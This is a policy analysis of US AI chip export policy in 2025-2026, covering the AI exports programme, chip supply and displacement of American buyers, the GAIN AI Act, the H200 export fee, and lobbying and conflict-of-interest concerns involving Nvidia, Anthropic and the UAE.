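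Companies submitted 78 applications during the April to June 2026 application period, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A Commerce Department official said that was three times as many as expected. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) also reports that officials worried they had too few staff for the work.

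On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Packages that buyers choose get faster export-control reviews, priority help from the US government and priority referrals for federal financing. The help is conditional (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*, 2026).

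A consortium can receive one of the 33 designations without having a foreign customer for its package, and the department has not published a sales total. It will take longer to learn whether the programme wins business that would otherwise have gone to Chinese suppliers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might approve deals that the industry would have made anyway. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its existing cloud architecture, data tools and AI agents, and the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A new contract in one of those countries would not be good evidence that the programme had worked.

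A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies seek help with individual deals without offering every layer. This is more practical for buyers that need only one part of a system. But if the department supports sales of hardware alone, customers can use Chinese products for the other layers.

The largest recent deals came from direct negotiations between governments. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). If Qatar spent $10 billion of that on GB300s at $40,000 each, it would get 250,000 chips, about 19 times its three-year cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. Like the programme's designations, the agreement permits sales but does not show that any chips have been delivered.

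### Chinese chips and clouds abroad

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it exports, but public evidence from 2025 suggests the number is small. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not yet closed a deal. Later that year, Huawei's South Korean subsidiary said it planned to sell the Ascend 950 there in 2026.

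Even a determined export campaign by Huawei would be small compared with the American deals. A tenth of its estimated 2026 output would provide the computing power of about 88,000 H100s, roughly a third of what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should provide. Foreign buyers would also face the legal risk of using Ascend chips.

Chinese cloud companies have expanded much further. In September 2025 Alibaba had 29 cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve nearby customers), including those in China, and planned its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Huawei and Tencent also run regions across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Latin America.

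The number of regions is a poor measure of the amount of business, because some are small. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 62% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Alibaba had about 4%, and most of its cloud revenue comes from China. A Chinese cloud provider's main advantage abroad is often its existing customers, since Chinese online shops and game companies can keep using it when they expand.

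These clouds have depended on American chips for their most demanding AI services, which BIS's November 2026 rule now restricts. If they shrink those services abroad, they will leave more customers to American clouds. If they install Huawei's chips instead, Huawei will get its first large foreign users.

### Which models people use

China competes best in AI models, mainly because many of its developers give their models away. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models just under 16%. Downloads overstate use, because an automated system may download the same model many times and some people never run the models they download. The figures also include downloads in China and the United States, not just the rest of the world.

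OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, has better evidence of actual use. It examined its traffic up to late 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the text on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. A year earlier they had handled as little as 1%. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

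DeepSeek use varies greatly between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek was also popular in countries where American services are restricted or unavailable, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's success, except perhaps to persuade the US government to help American exporters.

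American companies were well ahead among ordinary users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and no Chinese chatbot had a comparable following outside China. American developers also earned far more from their models. The figures for 2025 suggest that Chinese models were doing well with programmers and in poorer countries, while American ones kept most of the paying customers. These figures are about a year old and may be out of date, since Chinese models went from 1% to 13% of OpenRouter's traffic in about a year.

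### Does the chip seller win the country?

A country that relies on American chips can still choose a Chinese AI model, as Singapore's example shows. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, based a new version of its South-East Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. American chips dominated the local market throughout.

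Customers can change some layers of AI technology much faster than others. A data centre building lasts for decades and a chip for perhaps five years. Moving a company's data from one cloud to another may take months. A programmer can often connect an application to a different model in an afternoon, although testing it properly takes longer. A chip sale therefore secures several years of hardware business but has little influence on which model the customer uses.

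As long as buyers have no good alternative to Nvidia, selling chips gives the United States some influence, as it did in the UAE. But the United States has to use that influence to get specific promises about the other layers.

Contracts in the Gulf show how much those promises can vary. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four projects that used or planned to use American technology. In one, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres under a binding agreement with G42. G42 agreed to exclude Chinese customers, a joint committee checks compliance, and Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates.

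In Saudi Arabia, Amazon was to run the cloud in one of Humain's projects, while Humain was to own and operate the entire system in another project, with Nvidia. Chavez found no comparable public security agreement for either. Nvidia could make the same profit on each chip in all these arrangements, but only some would give an American cloud company control over who used the machines. Chavez warns that such projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned" without effective oversight and continued US leverage.

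Stricter terms would also deter some buyers. Many governments buy their own data centres because they want to choose their models and keep foreign companies away from their data. If Washington insisted on an American operator and American models, some would buy fewer American chips or wait for Huawei's. Nvidia would lose those sales, so it has a commercial reason to oppose the conditions that would most help American model developers.

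## Do exports take computing power from American users?

When Nvidia sells a chip to a buyer in Riyadh or Shanghai, an American buyer may have to wait longer for one. In September 2025 Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because AI chips were scarce, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use" (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*). He was right only if factories could not make another chip and an American data centre could have bought the exported one and plugged it in.

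### When an export displaces an American buyer

Suppose factories can make 100 chips a month and American users want 100. If chip companies send 10 to Malaysia, Americans get 90. If the factories raise production to 110, Americans lose nothing. They also lose nothing if their data centres have electricity for only 85 chips, because they could not have run the other 15.

Let *K* be the number of chips that factories can make, *D* the number Americans want at current prices, *P* the number that US data centres can power and *X* the number exported. The number American users lose is:

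min(D, P) + X − K, or zero if that is negative

Exports may lead Americans to pay more for chips rather than wait longer for them. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights expected Chinese orders to compete directly with those of existing customers, and thought this might let Nvidia raise its average price enough to cover the government's 25% charge.

### Chip supply in 2026

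The three main inputs for AI chips were all in short supply at the start of 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could make. Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and TSMC's advanced packaging was sold out until at least mid-2026.

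Chip supply grew quickly in the second half of 2026 but did not catch up with demand. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU processors, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply, and Nvidia was reporting supply constraints. Memory will probably remain scarce into 2027, because new SK Hynix and Micron plants will not reach mass production before then.

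Nvidia does not publish waiting times, but in late 2025 it reportedly had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips, equal to nearly ten months of its entire output that year. Rental prices also suggested a shortage. The median rate for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, according to IFP, although older chips usually get cheaper to rent.

### Power connections in the United States

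Some American companies have had chips they could not use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that his main problem was a shortage of power and finished buildings, and that he might have chips in storage with nowhere to plug them in. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that large data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target in a December 2025 auction for generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027.

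Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026. If 1,000 chips require 2 megawatts, these will need about 12 gigawatts of power. If 72% of them go to the United States, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for recent years, American data centres would need about 8.5 gigawatts of new power in a year for Nvidia's chips alone, roughly the output of eight or nine large nuclear reactors.

Chips seem to have limited the United States as a whole in late 2026, while power limited particular companies and regions. If power had been the main limit nationally, American buyers would have cut their orders and Nvidia would have had spare Blackwell chips. A developer with enough money can sometimes avoid a slow grid connection, as xAI did by running gas turbines in Memphis, but a chip designer that needs more high-bandwidth memory has only three large suppliers.

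Scarce power may also explain why companies wanted to rent H200s but not buy new ones. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. A B200 does about 60% more arithmetic per watt than an H200, so a company filling a new data centre prefers B200s. H200s that already have power and cooling are still easy to rent out.

### What 100,000 H200s cost American buyers

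Exporting an H200 from Nvidia's stock takes no computing power from Americans if none of them would buy the chip at the price on offer. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Chinese buyers were offering about $27,000 each, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that American buyers saw online but more than the $17,000 to $19,000 that some customers could reportedly negotiate. IFP found only weak public evidence that exports from this stock would deprive Americans of chips.

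Making new H200s for export is more likely to take computing power from American users, because they use parts that could go into newer chips. Each H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and each B200 has eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, American users could lose the equivalent of 171,000 H100s while China gained 100,000. IFP presents this 1.7 ratio of American loss to Chinese gain as a maximum, which assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output.

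The loss is smaller if a different part is the bottleneck. The GB300's memory stacks have 12 dies each instead of eight. The H200 has one large processor die, while the B200 has two of similar size. The last column of the table assumes that American users would have received three-quarters of the newer chips, which is IFP's estimate of the US share of the world's AI compute.

| Scarce part | Number in an H200 | Number in the newer chip | Newer chips lost | H100-equivalents lost worldwide | H100-equivalents lost by Americans |
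| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 8 (B200) | 75,000 | 171,000 | 128,000 |
| Memory dies | 48 | 96 (GB300) | 50,000 | 125,000 | 94,000 |
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 (B200) | 50,000 | 114,000 | 85,000 |
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IFP concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200. On these figures, that is true if finished memory stacks are the bottleneck, but otherwise only if American users would have received at least 80% to 88% of the newer chips. Packaging is probably less of a problem, because the American company Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s meant for China.

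Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, denies that exporting H200s reduces the supply of Nvidia's newest chips. In CSIS's *Export Controls* he points out that the H200 and the Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes, packaging and generations of memory. Nvidia cannot put an H200's memory into a Rubin, but Howell leaves out the B200, which uses the same memory as the H200. He also treats the factories as more separate than they are. TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre lines share 85% to 90% of their tools, and SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both generations on the same process. In March 2026, while Nvidia waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubins.

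Factories need time to make that switch, so an order for new H200s takes longer to affect the supply of Rubins than the supply of B200s. The immediate loss of computing power for American users should therefore shrink as Rubins replace Blackwell chips such as the B200.

Before that pause, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. At IFP's maximum rate, their memory could have gone into 188,000 B200s, with the computing power of about 430,000 H100s. Any loss to American users occurred when the factories used up the parts, whether or not Beijing later let the chips in. Nvidia seems to have delivered at most 130,000 H200s to China in 2026, and its existing stock could have covered those deliveries unless it had sold that stock elsewhere. The new production may therefore have reduced the computing power available to American users without adding to China's.

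The loss was still less than 2% of the computing power Nvidia was expected to produce in 2026. It would have been about 6.5% if Nvidia had made from scratch all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May.

Each chip sold to the Gulf can take more computing power from American data centres, because Gulf buyers want the newest models. A data centre in Texas cannot install a GB300 that goes to Riyadh, but an American developer may still use that chip over a network.

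### Where the world's AI compute stands

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. About 10% is in China, including chips China made itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. The largest sites are even more concentrated. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the world's 60 largest, counting those under construction. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

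Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This share includes compute in their data centres in other countries. The share for all American companies is higher, because others such as xAI and CoreWeave also own compute.

Who uses the chips is hardest to establish. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest ranks adverts, recommends videos or serves ordinary businesses. Chinese companies use more compute than they own because they also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes from its Chinese totals.

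Epoch AI's ownership figures also exclude smuggled chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Depending on the mix of models, that is roughly the computing power of 1.1 million to 1.7 million H100s, near or above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025. They believe re-export from the United States is the largest source. If so, some chips that appear to be in America have left.

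The same cluster can therefore count towards different countries' shares:

| Cluster | Location | Owner of the chips | Main user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | United States | American | American |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | Probably Emirati | American |
| ByteDance's rented chips at Oracle's US sites | United States | American | Chinese |
| Datasection's Blackwells | Japan | Japanese | Chinese |
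| Tencent's licensed H200s, if delivered | China | Chinese | Chinese |

### How exports change the shares

Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If the shares since 2022 still applied, the United States had about 31.7 million and China 4.4 million, a lead of 7.2 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage higher, at about 9 to 1.

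Adding 880,000 H200s in China would reduce the lead from 7.2 to 6.0. If making them also deprived American users of newer chips at IFP's maximum rate, the lead would fall further, to 5.7. Most of the change comes from China's gain, because the same number of chips is a much larger share of China's total than of America's. An official who cares mainly about the lead should therefore worry about H200 exports even if they come entirely from unwanted stock.

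The effect on one year's production could be larger. In an earlier report, IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips Chinese companies bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but the H200 does not.

Building a data centre abroad instead of at home affects the share of the world's computing power located in the United States more than the share Americans can use. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have about two million H100-equivalents. Counting those chips in the world total, the United States would host 69% with the campus in Abu Dhabi, compared with about 73% if it were in Texas, but OpenAI could use the machines in either place.

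Host countries are likely to gain a larger share of computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects AI data centres in Europe to grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, if companies mostly build what they have announced. Whether that counts as an American loss depends on what the United States is trying to achieve. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats AI infrastructure as a contest in which democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". By that measure, a data centre in Norway is a gain because it adds to democracies' combined computing power.

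### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act would have required a chip company seeking a licence to sell to China or another country of concern to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal, after a public notice of at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov. The company would also have had to fill outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)).

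Nvidia replied that it would "never deprive American customers" to serve other countries, and that the act tried to solve a problem that did not exist. Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that the act would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's reply is convincing for chips from unwanted stock, but less so for new production, since the company decided to move capacity from H200s to Rubins.

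Unlike Nvidia, some of its largest customers supported the act. Microsoft did so publicly, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff it also supported the act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, was another supporter. Meta and Google took no public position.

The supporters had commercial reasons as well as any security concerns. The act would have moved them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue for chips, and a longer wait for Alibaba would have helped Microsoft and Amazon win customers abroad. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, although it had also argued for strict chip controls on security grounds for some time. Legisletter's *H.R. 5885* describes a further benefit in the House version, which would have let a "Trusted United States Person"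 with strong physical and cyber security avoid some existing licence rules. A large American cloud company could probably have qualified and shipped chips to its own foreign data centres more easily.

The White House opposed the act. In September 2025, David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and the administration worried that it would interfere with plans to spread American chips around the world and with recent deals with China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it that October as part of the annual defence bill, but the House version did not include it. By December, the final text was expected to leave it out, while a separate measure to restrict American investment in Chinese technology was likely to survive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

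### Problems with a right of first refusal

A right of first refusal gives foreign companies less reason to negotiate for chips, because an American buyer could take the order after they had spent months agreeing a price. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* predicts that this risk, together with the public notices, would lower the value of American chips worldwide. It also says the act's wording is so vague that officials could easily second-guess whether a company had complied.

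The right also protects Americans against only part of the displacement. An American cloud company might decline an offer of 100,000 H200s and still lose 75,000 B200s because Nvidia used the memory to make the H200s. The act's requirement to clear American orders deals with this better, but while chips are scarce it is close to an export ban, because an American buyer is almost always waiting.

The January 2026 rule has the same difficulty, because BIS made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity but did not specify how to measure either effect. IFP notes that the promise not to delay American orders covers all of the applicant's advanced chips, including those for gaming. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming processors for 2026 because memory was scarce. On a strict reading, it is hard to see how newly made H200s could have qualified,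 yet BIS approved sales in large numbers. The wording "normal lead times" gave BIS some room to approve them, as did Nvidia's existing inventory.

IFP suggests that BIS ask applicants about their American orders, prices and waiting times, and ask TSMC and the memory makers what they would produce if Nvidia did not make the chips for China. Those answers would be much better evidence than an exporter's promise. The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the most direct successor to the GAIN AI Act, would write a supply condition for less advanced chips into law.

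### Does this turn export control into industrial policy?

Howell objects more broadly that export controls should protect national security, and that telling Nvidia which chips to make, and for whom, is economic planning. He compares it to the American government's mid-century control over prices and operations in transport and telecommunications, which it largely abandoned from the 1970s because markets gave better results. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) similarly objects that the act would work as a price control and disrupt supply chains.

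The line between the two is less clear than Howell suggests. A rival's access to compute is a security concern, and the United States' advantage depends on how much compute each country has. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January that its conditions were meant to stop the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding American "capabilities or supply capacity". The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government make companies fill defence orders before commercial ones.

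But that law gives priority to particular uses, while the GAIN AI Act would have given it to any American buyer. The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a chip that the act kept at home might well have been used to recommend videos. Giving an American video service priority over a foreign hospital may be good for the American economy, but it does little for security.

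To limit what China can do, BIS could cap the total compute it licenses for Chinese buyers, which would work whether or not chips were scarce. Blocking new H200 production would free at most a few per cent of Nvidia's output for American users. Faster power connections would give more computing power to the companies that have chips in storage, and more memory factories would help all American users.

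## Commercial influence on the rules and their enforcement

Since August 2025 the US government has claimed a share of some chip sales that need its approval. Chip companies lobby for those sales, while other companies and many members of Congress oppose them. An Emirati fund with an interest in US chip policy has also done business with the president's family. In November 2026 reporters described limits on an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers, which extended concern about commercial influence from the rules to their enforcement.

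### How the government takes its share

Trump said in August 2025 that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. The government did not write these terms into a regulation at the time, and Nvidia warned investors that a demand for part of its revenue could lead to lawsuits.

The government charges a 25% import duty on the H200. The January rule in effect makes the Taiwanese-made chips pass through the United States on their way to China, so US customs can charge the duty when they arrive there.

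Trump created the duty in his January 2026 proclamation on semiconductors, using section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty applies only to chips within narrow ranges of total processing performance and memory bandwidth, which cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips due for re-export. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they export the goods, but the proclamation rules that out.

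### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the US Constitution forbids the federal government to tax goods that leave any state for another country. It can still charge exporters for a service, the Supreme Court has held, if the charge matches the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the port. A percentage of a chip's price would have the same weakness if the government called it a fee for handling the licence. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee for processing a licence application.

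The government could argue that the export clause did not cover the H20, because those chips could go from Asia to China without entering any American state. It would still have needed legal authority to take the money, and it never published a legal basis for doing so.

The government has clearer authority for the H200 duty, because Congress gave the president power over imports. But sending the chips through the United States also makes them exports from a state, so the wording of the Constitution's Export Clause covers them. The government can reply that the duty is due on arrival and that nobody has a constitutional right to a refund. A court might instead look at how the duty works and notice that it exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country.

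Nvidia and AMD would have the strongest standing to sue, but they could lose their licences if they won, so the courts may never decide the question.

### What the government has received

The government has not published a total for either arrangement. The table gives estimates of the government's share, based on the companies' reported sales and the assumption that the companies paid the full percentage of the sale price.

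| Sales to China | Reported revenue | Government's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20, quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million | $7.5 million |
| AMD MI308, last quarter of 2025 | About $390 million | $59 million |
| Nvidia Hopper chips, quarter to July 2026 | Under $900 million | Under $225 million |
| Nvidia Hopper chips, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

These sales would have produced less than $900 million in duty, plus an amount for the quarters the table leaves out. The true figure could be much lower, because customs charges the duty on the import's declared value, which may be below the price the Chinese customer later pays. If Nvidia declared $10,000 for a chip it sold for $30,000, the duty would be $2,500, or about 8% of the sale price.

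### Why a percentage does not follow the harm

In the invented example used earlier, a seller makes a $20 million margin on 1,000 chips sold for $30 million, and the sale brings other Americans $2 million of benefits. The right fee is the security cost minus that $2 million, which can be far from a 25% fee.

| Security cost | Fee that would match it | As a share of the price | What a 25% fee charges |
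| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $3 million | 10% | $7.5 million |
| $10 million | $8 million | 27% | $7.5 million |
| $50 million | $48 million | 160% | $7.5 million |

The 25% fee is close to the right amount in the middle case, but when the chips do $50 million of harm, it is less than a sixth of what it should be. Nvidia still makes the sale in all three cases, because it keeps at least $12.5 million of its margin after paying the fee. A 25% fee stops only sales with a margin below a quarter of the price, and few of Nvidia's sales have margins that low.

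Prices also depend on bargaining, so the government can get less per chip from orders that add more to China's computing power. If Tencent negotiated a price of $25,000 a chip for 150,000 H200s, the government would get $6,250 for each, compared with $8,750 for each of ten chips sold to a small laboratory at $35,000.

A fee based on processing power would match the harm more closely, especially if it rose with the amount of compute a buyer already had. But officials would first have to estimate the harm to national security, and they have not published such an estimate. No fee would be high enough for some buyers, such as missile designers, because money would not undo the damage from helping them.

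Opponents of the fee also worry that it gives the government a reason to approve sales, though the revenue is too small to make this a strong motive. If all 879,868 approved chips reached China at $25,000 to $35,000 each, a 25% share would bring in $5.5 billion to $7.7 billion, about 0.1% of a year's federal revenue, and BIS would not keep the money. The fee's effect on other governments may matter more. The Netherlands and Japan restrict their own companies' sales to China partly at Washington's request, and they have less reason to accept the security argument if the United States sells exceptions.

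### Nvidia's lobbying and access

Nvidia's federal disclosures show that its lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to almost $5 million in 2025. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China. Nvidia is one of the trade association's many members, and it is unclear how much of the money came from Nvidia.

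Even $10.5 million is small compared with the possible gain. At a two-thirds margin, the approved H200s and similar chips would be worth at least $14 billion to Nvidia and AMD, so the campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by even a tenth of a percentage point. Nvidia made $10.5 million in net profit about every 20 minutes in the October quarter. Almost any large company could afford such a campaign, but far fewer have a lawyer who speaks to officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick several times a day, as Teter does, according to CBS News' sources.

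Nvidia's access to the administration has not always got it what it wanted. Lutnick invited Huang to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025, according to a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and the government restricted the H20 that month. Huang met Trump again in July, days before the government reversed the decision. The timing suggests that Huang's argument helped, but officials were also bargaining with China over rare earths, and David Sacks already supported the sales.

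*What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) provides firmer evidence that Nvidia helped write the terms of its own sales. It draws on the transcript of Teter's interview under oath with House investigators on 2 December. Teter testified that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal to Washington.

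Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, which know the product and can spot rules that will not work, but here the Chinese customers also had a chance to edit terms meant to restrain them. The testimony does not establish which of their edits, if any, reached the final rule. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had ended up. Such checks matter because the January rule depends heavily on the buyers' promises.

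Pressure may also have affected how BIS handled the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pushed staff to approve sales faster. This fits the House committee's finding that every application had a "low" rating for diversion risk. But the sources are anonymous, and Kessler may simply have been carrying out a decision Trump had announced months before.

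Another worry is that Nvidia misled officials about smuggling. In May 2025 it dismissed Anthropic's warnings about smuggled chips as "tall tales", and Huang told reporters that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026, after the first Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked whether such remarks had influenced the decision to grant licences (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). By December Huang had told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. The remarks were wrong, but officials had their own investigators and did not have to rely on Nvidia's account.

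### Who lobbies for tighter controls

Anthropic has been the most outspoken AI developer in favour of strict controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The company spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group whose aims include chip export controls and AI safeguards. The gift was about four times Nvidia's 2025 lobbying budget, although the group also spends on causes other than export controls.

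Anthropic could gain commercially from tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers and buys large amounts of computing power. But it has also publicly opposed the main supplier of AI chips, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Short-term commercial interest alone may not explain that opposition.

Members of Congress can win votes and attention by being tough on China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "Profit will never come before patriotism". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk", as recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Party advantage can explain some of the Democrats' interest in a scandal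 under a Republican president, but it explains less well why the Republicans Scott, Banks and Brian Mast pressed for tighter limits on sales that their own president had approved.

Whatever the companies' commercial interests, Nvidia's claim about Huawei and Anthropic's claim about Chinese compute can both be checked against production figures. For the next few years, those figures support Anthropic's claim over Nvidia's.

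### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

The most serious conflict-of-interest concern involves the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, the Emirati investment company that was promised favourable licence review in the July 2026 rule.

In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family, announced that MGX would pay for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. World Liberty invests the dollars it receives in safe assets such as Treasury bills and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn it $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the tokens. World Liberty would have earned nothing if MGX had paid in ordinary dollars. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump and the UAE's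 president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported a larger and earlier deal at the end of January 2026. A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration, and $187 million of that went to Trump family entities. Warren called the deal "corruption, plain and simple" and demanded that the administration reverse its decision to sell AI chips to the UAE.

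The White House replied that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there was no conflict of interest. Trump said his sons were handling the business. World Liberty denied that the investment was connected to chip policy. BIS's stated reasons for the July rule, such as the UAE's help against Iran, were unrelated to the family.

The president's family therefore made money from a foreign official whose companies needed US export licences. No public evidence shows that the payments bought a decision, and *The New York Times* reached the same conclusion in September 2025 when it examined the stablecoin and chip deals together. The Commerce Department made G42 wait until November 2025 for approval and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain an identical allowance, which both count against a simple exchange. MGX also still needs a licence for every AI chip, although how MGX is treated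 matters less when G42, which the same man runs, does not need one for every chip.

Most federal officials would have had to step aside from decisions that affected a family business in this way. The criminal law on conflicts of interest exempts the president, so the public has to rely on disclosure. World Liberty did not disclose the $500 million deal, and the government considered and approved chip sales for a year before newspapers reported it.

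### The reported limits on the Megaspeed investigators

Bloomberg and *The New York Times* published the main accounts of the Megaspeed inquiry on 9 November 2026. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) relays their reporting that someone at the Commerce Department told investigators in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Teter had telephoned Kessler some weeks earlier. In a Senate Banking Committee letter dated 11 November, Warren and Senator Chris Coons wrote that the call concerned Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive.

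The investigators were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. In August 2025 Teter emailed them to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its inquiry and then took over the case.

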